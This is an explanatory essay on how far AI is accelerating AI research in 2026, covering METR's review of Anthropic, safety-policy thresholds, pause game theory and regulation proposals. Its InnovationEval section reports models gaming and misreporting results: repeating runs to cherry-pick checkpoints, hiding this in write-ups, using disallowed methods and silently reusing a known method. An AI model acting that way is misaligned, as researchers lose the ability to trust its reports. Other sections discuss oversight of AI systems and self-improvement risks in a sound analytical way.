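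Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic added to its main codebase in May 2026. Before the company launched its coding agent in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the true gain, since lines of code measure quantity, not quality. Some of the extra code did jobs that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that this work would have taken a person four years.

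Thomas Kwa of METR has analysed what the eightfold figure implies for the speed of research. Suppose an engineer spends half the day writing code and half deciding what to write, and every piece of code needs the same amount of deciding. Even if writing took no time, output could only double. An eightfold rise therefore means deciding has become faster too, or that much of the new code gets less thought or matters less. One participant in the discussion of Kwa's post suggested that teams now test more product ideas but find good ones about as often as before. Kwa gives his conclusions as his own opinion, and some of his colleagues disagree.

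Staff estimates are even harder to interpret. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams, and the median answer was that they produced about four times as much as they would have without AI. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20 percent faster, although it had slowed them down by 19 percent. The tools were much weaker then, but the trial shows how wrong people can be about their own speed. METR (2026) had also criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, framing and coarse questions, and found that the company had counted one missing answer as a no.

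Tests with a measurable result don't rely on self-report. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI model. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The factor of 52 depends on how slow the starting code was, so it does not mean that Anthropic can train its own models 52 times faster. The comparison with a person is still fair, because both worked on the same task.

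Another project let Claude design the experiments as well. Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The problem matters because people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. Results were scored by how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two researchers closed about 23 percent of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing.

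The agents proposed the hypotheses, tested them and shared their findings with one another, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The agents also had far more time than two people working a normal week, who put in about 80 hours between them. Most seriously, the result did not carry over cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells. The agents may partly have found what worked on this test rather than what works in general, a common failure when a program can check its score without limit.

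Anthropic's third test comes closest to measuring research judgement. From sessions in which researchers had worked with Claude on an open-ended problem, such as why a training run kept crashing, the company picked 129 moments when the researcher had taken an unhelpful direction. It gave various models only the work up to that point and had them propose a next step. A separate copy of Claude, with access to how the session turned out, then judged whether the model or the person had made the better choice. The best model of November 2025 beat the person 51 percent of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64 percent of the time in April 2026.

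The researcher had made a poor choice at each of these moments, so a model's suggestion did not have to be very good to beat it. Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, and the models' suggestions won only about 20 percent of the time. If every decision were either good or poor, a model with these success rates would match the researchers overall only if about 68 percent of their decisions were poor. This estimate is rough, because real sessions presumably contain many decisions in between. The rise from 51 to 64 percent is better evidence, because every model faced the same moments. It suggests that models are getting better at noticing poor choices, which would be useful to a researcher even if the model could not lead the project.

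### METR's eleven weeks with Anthropic's data

All these company figures are self-reported. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, Anthropic let METR examine internal records and interview about 15 of its staff. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at the equivalent of two and a half full-time people. METR took no payment but used free access to Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse data. It saw benchmark scores for unreleased models but did not ask to try them.

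METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The team was not unanimous, and it would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. News reports tended to omit that the estimate covers only well-specified tasks. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), for instance, says the company is developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year ago.

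The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score for each model. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the method, explains that the index places models and benchmarks on a common scale. A model that passes hard tests therefore scores higher than one that passes only easy tests, even if the two never took the same test. An analyst then fits one straight line to the scores from an earlier period and another to those from a later period. The acceleration is the second slope divided by the first. METR found an acceleration of 1.9, which is the result if, for example, scores rose by 10 points a year before October 2025 and by 19 points a year afterwards.

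The estimate's confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only uncertainty about each model's score. The index has no natural unit, so nobody knows whether a step from 150 to 160 is as large as one from 140 to 150. That depends on how difficult the analyst assumes the tests are. Under other assumptions, most of which fit the data about equally well, METR got figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When it included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's models had also improved rather slowly before late 2025, which makes the later rise look steeper.

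METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, the amount of computing used to train a model, did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the speedup. On that guess, if progress is now twice as fast as before, without AI's help it would be about 1.2 times as fast. The guess is uncertain, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about the share. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that one researcher told METR people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to program, and that they now try far more ideas. Another researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

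It also matters whether the acceleration will last. *Better Models, Better Tools, or a Positive Feedback Loop?* (Zinner, 2026) notes that Anthropic's technical reports had suggested a one-time jump with Mythos Preview. Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify in that model to human research. METR considered a lasting change more plausible after seeing data on newer, unreleased models. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

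The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He acknowledges the estimates could be wrong or bottlenecks could appear. One year of faster progress can't show whether each generation of models speeds up work on the next enough to outweigh the problems getting harder. METR found that AI working alone could not yet produce major advances in the core work of training a model, though staff had seen "signs of life".

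Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic could redact anything that was not public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of progress in algorithms and details of bottlenecks. The company said it wanted to withhold information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to verify. Before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing between making models more capable and making them safe. That check would have helped show what the company is steering towards, which a measurement of speed does not.

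METR's access revealed a gap between what Anthropic told the public and what it wrote privately. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." The private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) adds that Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.

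### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October 2026 that it had seen no significant speed-up in its AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. The finding appears in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on the model of that name, and is summarised in Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). The company's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate, and about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing and more investment in the organisation.

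A few weeks later Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called recursive self-improvement, in its loose sense, a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The two statements can both be true. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, a company would slow down without AI's help, so a steady pace may be due to AI. But companies also have reasons to give a low figure in a safety document, where a high one may bring new duties, and a high figure in an interview. Anthropic's public and private estimates in August differed in a similar way.

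In October 2025 OpenAI said that nearly all its engineers used its coding agent, Codex, and that they were merging 70 percent more sets of code changes each week. The same month its chief executive, Sam Altman, set targets of an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. In February 2026 the company said that early versions of a coding model had helped debug that model's own training. These early figures don't measure how much faster OpenAI's models were improving, but the targets show that OpenAI was deliberately trying to automate research and that its managers would count removing human work as success.

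### An attempt to repeat a discovery

Epoch AI, the research group behind the capabilities index, tested whether agents could do a whole piece of AI research without people. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the test, called InnovationEval. Epoch picked a recent paper that introduced a training technique in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. It then asked models that had never seen the paper to invent a technique that would improve on a strong existing method by as much as the paper's technique did.

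The two models were Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Each got 3,000 hours of computing on AI training chips and no internet access. On a generous reading, Sol's method produced 35 percent of the original paper's gain. But it made training much slower, and part of its score came from methods that the task's rules did not allow. Epoch corrected for both and lowered the figure to 15 percent, and Sol seems to have reached even that by copying older methods. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

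Both models nevertheless presented their work as a success. They had repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best results. If a useless method's score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of two points, the best of ten runs will look about three points better than the average run. Fable 5 described the repeats in its working notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model in training). Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's not at all. Both write-ups also made old ideas look new. Owen and Bye leave open whether this was deliberate cheating or confusion. In either case, a person would have to check every result.

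Before Epoch finished the write-up, newer models came out whose training data probably included the paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of any model by partly rebuilding the paper's method without saying so. Fable 5.1 tried to use the method but gave up after several failed experiments. Neither matched the original, so the agents had trouble carrying out a known idea as well as thinking of a new one.

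This result is strong evidence against the view that AI research is already fully automated, but it comes from one paper and a handful of models. The agents also faced a hard comparison. Scientists mostly publish ideas that worked, so the agents were competing with an idea that had succeeded where many others had failed. The agents in Anthropic's supervision study, by contrast, competed with two people who had a week. Owen and Bye add that recent models did far better than models from a year earlier would have done.

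### Why the figures differ so much

Most of the disagreement arises because the figures measure different things. An AI can write 80 percent of a company's code, make its staff feel several times more productive and double its rate of progress, and still fail when it works without human help. At Anthropic, a researcher who sees an agent repeating useless runs can tell it to stop, but in InnovationEval no researcher could step in. The models also do best on tasks with a clear score, and both Anthropic's index and its supervision study consist of such tasks.

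The contrast between Anthropic and Google DeepMind is harder to explain. METR's figure of 1.4 for all developers together lies between the two companies' results. The two companies use different indexes and may differ in how much their researchers rely on agents. Anthropic's slow stretch before late 2025 made its later progress look faster, and Google may have had no such stretch. Anthropic may also really be ahead in automating its research. Outsiders can't tell how much each explanation contributes without the redacted evidence.

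### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl explained why adding processors to a computer helps less than people expect. Some parts of a job can't be divided among processors, and they take as long as ever. The same reasoning applies to any process in which only one part gets faster:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time spent on the part that gets faster, and s is how many times faster that part gets. For example, AlphaEvolve made one piece of software 23 percent faster, but this saved only 1 percent of Gemini's training time because that piece took up about 5 percent of it.

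Suppose an AI research project used to take 100 days, with 80 spent on programming and running experiments and 20 on choosing directions and judging results. If AI takes over the programming and experiments and does them ten times faster, those 80 days shrink to 8 and the project takes 28 days, which is about 3.6 times faster. Even if AI did that work instantly, the project would still take 20 days, so the speed-up can't exceed fivefold while people spend 20 days on the rest.

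| Share of the work that AI speeds up | AI 10 times faster | AI 100 times faster | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |

The law also helps reconcile two of METR's numbers. In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, which METR treated as very loose evidence. Progress as a whole was only about twice as fast. Both figures could be right if the staff's own work used to take up about 55 percent of the time needed to improve a model, and the rest went into things AI did not speed up, such as waiting for training runs. The calculation is only suggestive, because a rise on a benchmark index is not the same as a project finishing sooner.

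In the 100-day example, people's judgement took 20 percent of the time at the start and takes 71 percent after AI has sped up the rest. A manager who wants to go faster still will try to shorten that part first. Halving the time people spend on judgement would cut the project from 28 days to 18, which saves more time than an infinitely fast AI would. Anthropic reports that human review of code became a bottleneck as Claude wrote more of it, and the company now has an automated Claude reviewer read proposed changes. In a test on past changes, that reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier failures of the company's website. It is useful alongside human review, but it would be a poor replacement if it misses the other two-thirds.

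People also currently control this research through their judgement. By the counterfactual test, they steered the supervision study even though the agents did nearly all the work. If Anthropic's researchers had chosen another problem or rewarded another result, the agents would have pursued that instead. Judging results matters just as much, because a researcher who accepts a misleading write-up like Fable 5's may build the next model on a method that does nothing, or does something other than what the write-up claims. Some of Anthropic's staff already find it hard to keep up, and one wrote of days when "everything breaks and I don't understand why".

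Competition gives companies a reason to cut the time they spend on human judgement. If one company keeps its 20 days of human judgement per project and a rival cuts them to 5, a project takes the first company 28 days and the rival 13, so the rival finishes more than twice as many. Two of the conditions for Dafoe's mechanism are clearly present, since better models give their owner an advantage and the leading companies are closely matched. The third, that rivals can't agree on restraint, has held so far. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 4.7-fold in 2025 and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in 2026. More revenue pays for more computing, so a company that falls behind in research may also earn less and have less computing with which to catch up.

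Competition will tend to remove the human checks that protect the public before the ones that protect the company. A company that stops verifying its results will waste training runs worth millions of dollars on methods that don't work, so it has a selfish reason to keep the people who catch such errors. It has less reason to keep a check that takes two weeks and looks for a flaw that would harm only outsiders or appear only several generations later.

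### Whether models will learn to choose problems

If people always remain better than models at choosing what to work on, the time they take to choose will limit how fast AI research can go, as Amdahl's law describes, and companies will need to keep them in that role. If models learn to choose as well as people do, companies will no longer have that commercial reason to keep people in the role. The two sides in this dispute interpret the same evidence differently.

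Sceptics doubt that the trend will lead to anything dramatic. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, wrote that the big companies were all jumping on a "hype train", according to Scientific American. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa expects AI to keep progressing, perhaps faster, and sees no cause for concern in Anthropic's evidence. That evidence is much stronger for writing code than for choosing problems. When researchers had chosen well, the models usually did worse. Warnings about powerful AI can also serve a company that sells it, but that objection doesn't apply to METR's finding of a real acceleration.

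Anthropic replies that AI rarely advances through flashes of insight. Ideas such as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, arrive years apart, and in between researchers mostly make something larger, see what breaks and fix it. Claude is good at that kind of work. The company also thinks research taste, meaning a sense of which problems matter and which approaches are dead ends, may be another skill that models lack for a time and then acquire, as happened with explaining why a joke is funny. Anthropic concedes that it is unclear whether today's training methods can produce such judgement, and that a new idea may be necessary.

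The comparison with jokes has a weakness. Developers can train a model on a million explanations of jokes and have people rate its answers within minutes. It takes months or years to find out whether a research direction was good, and each company has only a few hundred such directions to learn from. Models may therefore learn to choose next steps, whose results arrive the same day, well before they can choose a programme of research. The next-step test is consistent with this but can't confirm it, because it did not cover longer decisions.

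Companies may not need models with good research taste if experiments are cheap enough. Suppose a researcher's ideas work one time in five and a model's one time in twenty. At $1,000 an experiment, the researcher spends $5,000 on each success and the model $20,000, which may be less than the researcher's salary for the time the work would take. At $10 million an experiment, the figures are $50 million and $200 million, so the researcher is well worth paying. Human taste should therefore matter longest in decisions about the largest training runs, which also most affect what the next model is like.

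Choosing a research problem also involves deciding which goals to pursue. A model might come to predict better than any researcher which of two projects will succeed, but it can't in the same sense be better at deciding whether the next model should be more persuasive or more honest, because that depends on what the people in charge want. People can keep this part of the role however capable the models become. But a company's leaders could keep it in name only, approving every plan because they can't follow the technical reasoning. An AI company could check for this by giving two groups of researchers the same agents and different goals for three months, then asking outsiders to tell from the resulting models which group had which goal.

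## Who decides whether AI may build its successors

On 10 November 2026 Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold for AI-accelerated progress set in its own safety policy. A policy threshold is a level of capability that, once reached, triggers duties under a company's safety policy or a law. Anthropic's leaders wrote this one, judged that the company had met it and will decide how to respond. No American law required them to ask permission.

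The statement appeared in an amended filing for Anthropic's planned share sale. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the three versions of that filing. On 26 October, the company warned investors that it might not notice a large acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. By 10 November, it had met the threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page, so the public learned of the decision from a document written for investors.

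### What counts as meeting the threshold

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives two ways to meet the threshold. One is to have models that could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. Anthropic does not think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, is close to that. The other is "dramatic acceleration", which has three conditions:

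- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at twice the rate they would without significant help from AI, and at twice the fastest rate it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models.
- Automated research or engineering could plausibly account for a large part of the doubling.
- If the trend continues, it seems likely to bring even greater acceleration.

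Doubling the rate means fitting two years of ordinary progress into one. In Anthropic's example, computing and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, together equivalent to a ninefold increase in computing. At double the rate, the gain in a year would be 81-fold (9 × 9).

The word "expects" mattered in November because Anthropic based its decision on future models and its overall rate of progress. One day earlier, it had written that Mythos 5.2 itself had probably not met the threshold. Expectations are worth counting because a benchmark shows faster progress only after researchers have done the work that caused it, so a company that waited for proof would always act late. But outsiders can check a measurement more easily than a forecast. The filing does not name the future models, the size of the speed-up or the date, and Zinner notes that Anthropic stopped METR from publishing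 material that included forecasts.

People had disagreed for months about whether Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. METR agreed with the company that its models of July 2026 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved at both organizations leaned towards thinking the models had not. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's published findings that the company had crossed it by early November. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

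Anthropic also changed the threshold's definition twice in the year it met the threshold, in April and in July. The July change dealt with a company whose progress would slow without AI but holds steady with it. For example, if the company's yearly gain would have dropped from ninefold to threefold but AI keeps it at ninefold, AI is making an enormous difference. Anthropic still would not count the threshold as met, because it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement. Google DeepMind, with its steady progress, may be in roughly this position. The choice is defensible, but it means the threshold mainly tracks speed. A company could hand most of its research decisions to AI and stay below the threshold if its pace of progress stayed steady.

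A company that defines its own threshold can move it when it becomes inconvenient. Anthropic did not do that here, or at least not by enough to avoid declaring that it had met the threshold, which is some evidence of good faith.

### What Anthropic now has to do

Under the policy, Anthropic plans to do five things at this threshold:

- pursue ambitious research on protecting its systems from the best-equipped attackers
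- log all critical AI development work, and have AI search the logs for security threats and for suspicious behaviour by employees or AI systems
- assess Claude's behaviour and tendencies systematically, and test how reliable those assessments are
- become better at finding ways around its own safeguards than the outsiders it pays to look for them
- publish what it finds, with review by at least one independent outside party

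None of this requires Anthropic to stop or slow building new models. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the commitment at this threshold as pursuing the relevant goals in the company's safety roadmap, and Anthropic calls such goals "not hard commitments". The logging would help people reconstruct what AI systems had done. But AI would do much of the reading, so people would still need a way to find out what it had missed.

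Anthropic recommends stricter measures for the whole industry. A developer at this threshold should be able to argue strongly that neither a team backed by a leading state nor an insider, even the chief executive, could steal or misuse its models to cause a catastrophe. The developer should also show that its models have no dangerous goals, while allowing for the possibility that AI systems have tampered with the evidence. Anthropic says it cannot commit to these measures unless others adopt them too.

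Until February 2026, Anthropic promised to reduce the risks of its own models to an acceptable level regardless of what its rivals did. In the post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky, who works at the company, expected the move away from hard commitments to upset some people. He pointed out that Anthropic had always been free to revise its policy, and had said it might do so if other developers didn't make similar promises.

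Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. In the first, it has or will soon have a model that crosses the threshold, and it has clear evidence that no competitor is about to follow. It would then delay as needed until it could show that the risk was contained, or until it lost its lead. In the second, every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, and Anthropic would delay until its own were as good. Neither promise applies in a close race against a rival with weak safety measures, which is when competitive pressure is greatest. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but it keeps that decision for itself.

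### Who can refuse, and who can only object

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is good enough and whether development goes ahead. They then tell their decision to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board. The board and the trust must approve a risk report only when the argument for going ahead depends heavily on the claim that rivals would create much of the risk anyway. A veto is sensible there because almost any company could make that claim.

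The trust's independence also has limits. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the October filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. He thinks the trust looks well suited to running a company, but not designed for AI safety.

Other people can object but cannot stop anything. At least 200 employees see each risk report in full, and staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously. The trust can ask for an outside review and must approve the choice of reviewer, who must not have a financial interest in Anthropic. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* says that Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low, but Anthropic did not need METR's agreement to continue.

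The terms of outside review vary. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed a different section of the August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, and disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed publication altogether. Anthropic removed nothing. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR is funded by donations. This protects METR from one kind of pressure, but it still needs the companies to give it access.

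California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The state's attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million for a violation. Anthropic keeps a separate document for complying with such laws. A developer can change its framework if it publishes the change and its reasons. The law therefore makes it harder for a company to break a promise quietly, but the company still chooses most of what it promises.

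### The same question at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also have thresholds for AI research. The comparison below uses OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of September 2025. Later revisions may differ.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold for speed | Double the rate of progress, observed or expected | A generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, kept up for several months | AI has substantially accelerated progress compared with historical rates |
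| Threshold for ability | Replacing all the company's researchers at competitive cost | An AI research scientist better than any person | Automating any Google team that works on improving AI, at competitive cost |
| Main consequence | Security research, logging, testing and outside review | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Stronger security and a review of the case for safety |
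| Final decision | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or a delegate; the board can reverse it | Committees within Google |

OpenAI also has a lower threshold, at which a model helps each researcher as much as a capable mid-career engineer would. Reaching it requires stronger security but not a halt. OpenAI's stricter rule is the only one of the three that clearly calls for stopping, but it applies only after a fivefold speed-up, so a company could quadruple its pace without triggering it. OpenAI also reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a dangerous system without comparable protection.

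According to FutureSearch, a forecasting company, Google DeepMind lists both of its thresholds as not reached for Gemini 4 Argon. The three companies' declarations are therefore hard to compare. If Google were progressing as fast as Anthropic but had always progressed at that speed, only Anthropic would have something to declare.

### Why no company wants to pause alone

In June 2026 Anthropic proposed that the world should have the option of slowing or pausing the development of the most advanced AI. Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, who leads the company's research institute, wrote the proposal (Quartz, 2026). They wrote that a pause by one laboratory alone "would change who the front-runner is" (The Nightly, *Anthropic urges AI pause, sees risk of losing control*) but would not bring about the public debate they consider missing.

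Their conditions for a pause that would work are demanding:

- Several well-funded laboratories at or near the front, in several countries, stop on the same terms (Fortune (2026)).
- Each can credibly verify that the others have stopped.
- They agree beforehand what would start a pause and what would end it.
- They agree who oversees it, and so who settles disputes about whether those conditions have arisen.

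The argument against a lone pause is largely right about timing. If a rival is three months behind, the leader's pause delays the next big advance by about three months. But a leader also shows others what is possible and gives them something to chase, and a company that gave up billions in revenue because its own results had alarmed it would warn governments more convincingly than any essay. Every laboratory can also use the same argument, in which case all of them keep going even though each would prefer a joint pause. The argument is therefore a good reason to seek an agreement, so it is a poor excuse for a company that does little to bring one about.

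SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Anthropic's institute planned to help build the verification systems that a pause would need, and to bring together policymakers and researchers. In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) went further and called for slower capability gains so that safety work could catch up. Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) notes that Sam Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably. But Mowshowitz interprets the October filing to mean that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators unilaterally and will slow down only if the industry does. The company also told investors that it would lose to its rivals unless AI came to build AI. These positions are consistent, though an investor could reasonably conclude that the company expects to race.

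### A game with two developers

A simple game shows what verification can and can't do. Two developers each choose whether to pause or race. The numbers are invented and give the first developer's payoffs; the second developer's are the same with the roles swapped.

| | The rival pauses | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 4 | 1 |

If its rival pauses, a developer gets 4 by racing and 3 by pausing. If its rival races, the developer gets 1 by racing and 0 by pausing. Each developer therefore does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 1 each, though they would have gotten 3 each if both had paused.

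Now suppose the developers agree to pause, and inspectors detect secret racing with probability q. A developer caught racing loses 5. Racing against a rival that keeps the agreement is then worth 4 − 5q on average, so pausing is better when 3 > 4 − 5q, which happens when inspectors catch more than one cheat in five (q > 0.2).

Mutual racing is still stable, however. If no agreement is in force, racing carries no penalty, and a developer that pauses alone still drops from 1 to 0. The game now has two stable outcomes, and whether a developer does better by pausing depends on how likely it thinks the other is to pause. If that probability is p, pausing is worth 3p and racing is worth p(4 − 5q) + (1 − p), so pausing is better when p × q > 0.2. With an even chance of detection, each developer must think it more than 40 percent likely that the other will pause. With perfect detection, the threshold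 falls to 20 percent.

This gives some support to Lifland's proposal in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. In the game, a first move that requires a sacrifice could raise p. If China still chose to race, Lifland would have the United States resume research as slowly as it could without falling behind. He quotes Amodei's opposing view that a pause is "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because Amodei thinks people can build it safely.

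The game leaves out a lot, including that there are more than two developers and that they choose repeatedly. More developers make full compliance less likely. If each of five rivals is 90 percent likely to comply, independently of the others, the chance that all of them do is only 59 percent. Repeated choices make cheating less attractive. A developer that cheats gains 1 today but, if the other side then races for good, loses 2 in every later round. Even without inspectors, it therefore does at least as well by keeping the agreement if the chance of another round is at least one in three. This no longer holds if one successful breach could decide the whole contest.

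The payoffs also depend on what developers believe. If they thought that winning the race carried a serious risk of disaster for themselves, racing alone might be worth 2 instead of 4. Pausing would then be the better response to a rival who pauses, even without a penalty, which is roughly why few people want to build mirror bacteria. The table also leaves out the public, which would bear most of the harm if something went wrong.

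### How anyone would know

The outcome of the game depends on q, and nobody knows how high q could be. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports that Anthropic cited agreements on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model. Under the main one, signed in 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles and let each other's inspectors into their bases. The United States left it in 2019, accusing Russia of building a missile it banned.

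AI is harder to inspect because, as EM360Tech points out, a data centre that trains a new model can look just like one that serves customers. The Council on Foreign Relations calls Anthropic's idea an extremely complex process of arms control. The largest training runs still need many chips and a lot of electricity, so inspectors who tracked the chips would have a fair chance of finding these runs. But agents can also make progress on self-improvement by finding better algorithms in thousands of small experiments, so inspectors would need to see what the computers were doing as well as how many there were.

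Evaluators working inside the companies could help. METR learned much more from eleven weeks of records and interviews than it could have from a satellite picture. But a Chinese laboratory would have to admit similar evaluators, and both governments would worry about spies. Anthropic removed much of METR's evidence because it might help competitors, and an inspector from a rival country would need to see such evidence.

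### Proposals for an outside authority

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published the *Statement on Superintelligence*. It called for a ban on developing AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would last until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build such AI safely, and "strong public buy-in". The computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed it, as did people from both ends of American politics. Unlike Anthropic's policy, the statement puts the burden of proof on those who want to go ahead. But it is only a few lines long and does not say who would measure consensus or public support. The organisers of the 2015 summit on gene editing left the same question open.

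Legislators have to fill such gaps. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would bar companies from deploying advanced AI unless they took part in a testing programme at the US Department of Energy. Violators would pay at least $1 million a day. The programme would test for loss of control as well as misuse, and would help Congress decide on permanent rules.

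Anthropic wrote its own bill and circulated it privately in Congress before Politico published it in October 2026. The Next Web reported that safety advocates thought it weaker than the main bill before Congress. Under Anthropic's draft, model evaluators would need no licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that a catastrophe was imminent. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, in wording that Anthropic called "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite.

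The court test addresses a real concern by protecting companies from an arbitrary or politically motivated ban. But it works poorly for self-improvement, where the evidence arrives late and the company holds most of it. To prove that disaster was close, a government would have to use forecasts it had probably never seen. Under the draft, self-improvement proceeds unless somebody steps in, as the bombing did under the American order of July 1945.

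Any law also has to define what it covers. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, Jackson asks how to tell routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement, and which arrangements call for stronger safeguards. One could, for example, treat an agent that fixes bugs under review differently from a group of agents that designs, trains and approves a new model. Such distinctions depend on what people and machines each do, so they would cover a company that delegated all its development to AI even if the pace stayed steady. They have no force until a government or a company adopts them.

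A law that applies only when a company releases a model would also miss much of what matters. Brinsa observes that a model can be helping to build its successor while the public still knows only the previous generation. To cover self-improvement, a regulator would need to authorise or at least inspect the company's internal use of AI.

Treaty proposals go furthest. In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted an agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs and forbid research towards superintelligence. Members would track advanced chips and verify how owners used them. The drafters acknowledged that the political will for it did not yet exist.

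| Proposal | Who authorises | Who checks | Who can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Statement on Superintelligence* | Nobody, until scientists agree and the public supports it | Not specified | Governments, if they enact the ban |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | The company, once it takes part in federal testing | The Department of Energy | The federal government, through fines |
| Anthropic's leaked draft | The company | Evaluators without a licence | A court, at the government's request |
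| Institute for Security and Technology's lines | Whoever adopts them | Whoever adopts them | Whoever adopts them |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute's treaty | Member states, within agreed limits | Inspectors who track chips and their use | Member states acting together |

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei set out principles for legislation. He argues that the size of the risk depends on the choices of those who build AI and the societies that govern it. Lifland welcomed the essay but doubted that an American slowdown alone could make the risk very small. He thinks doing so would take many years, much longer than the United States' lead over China.

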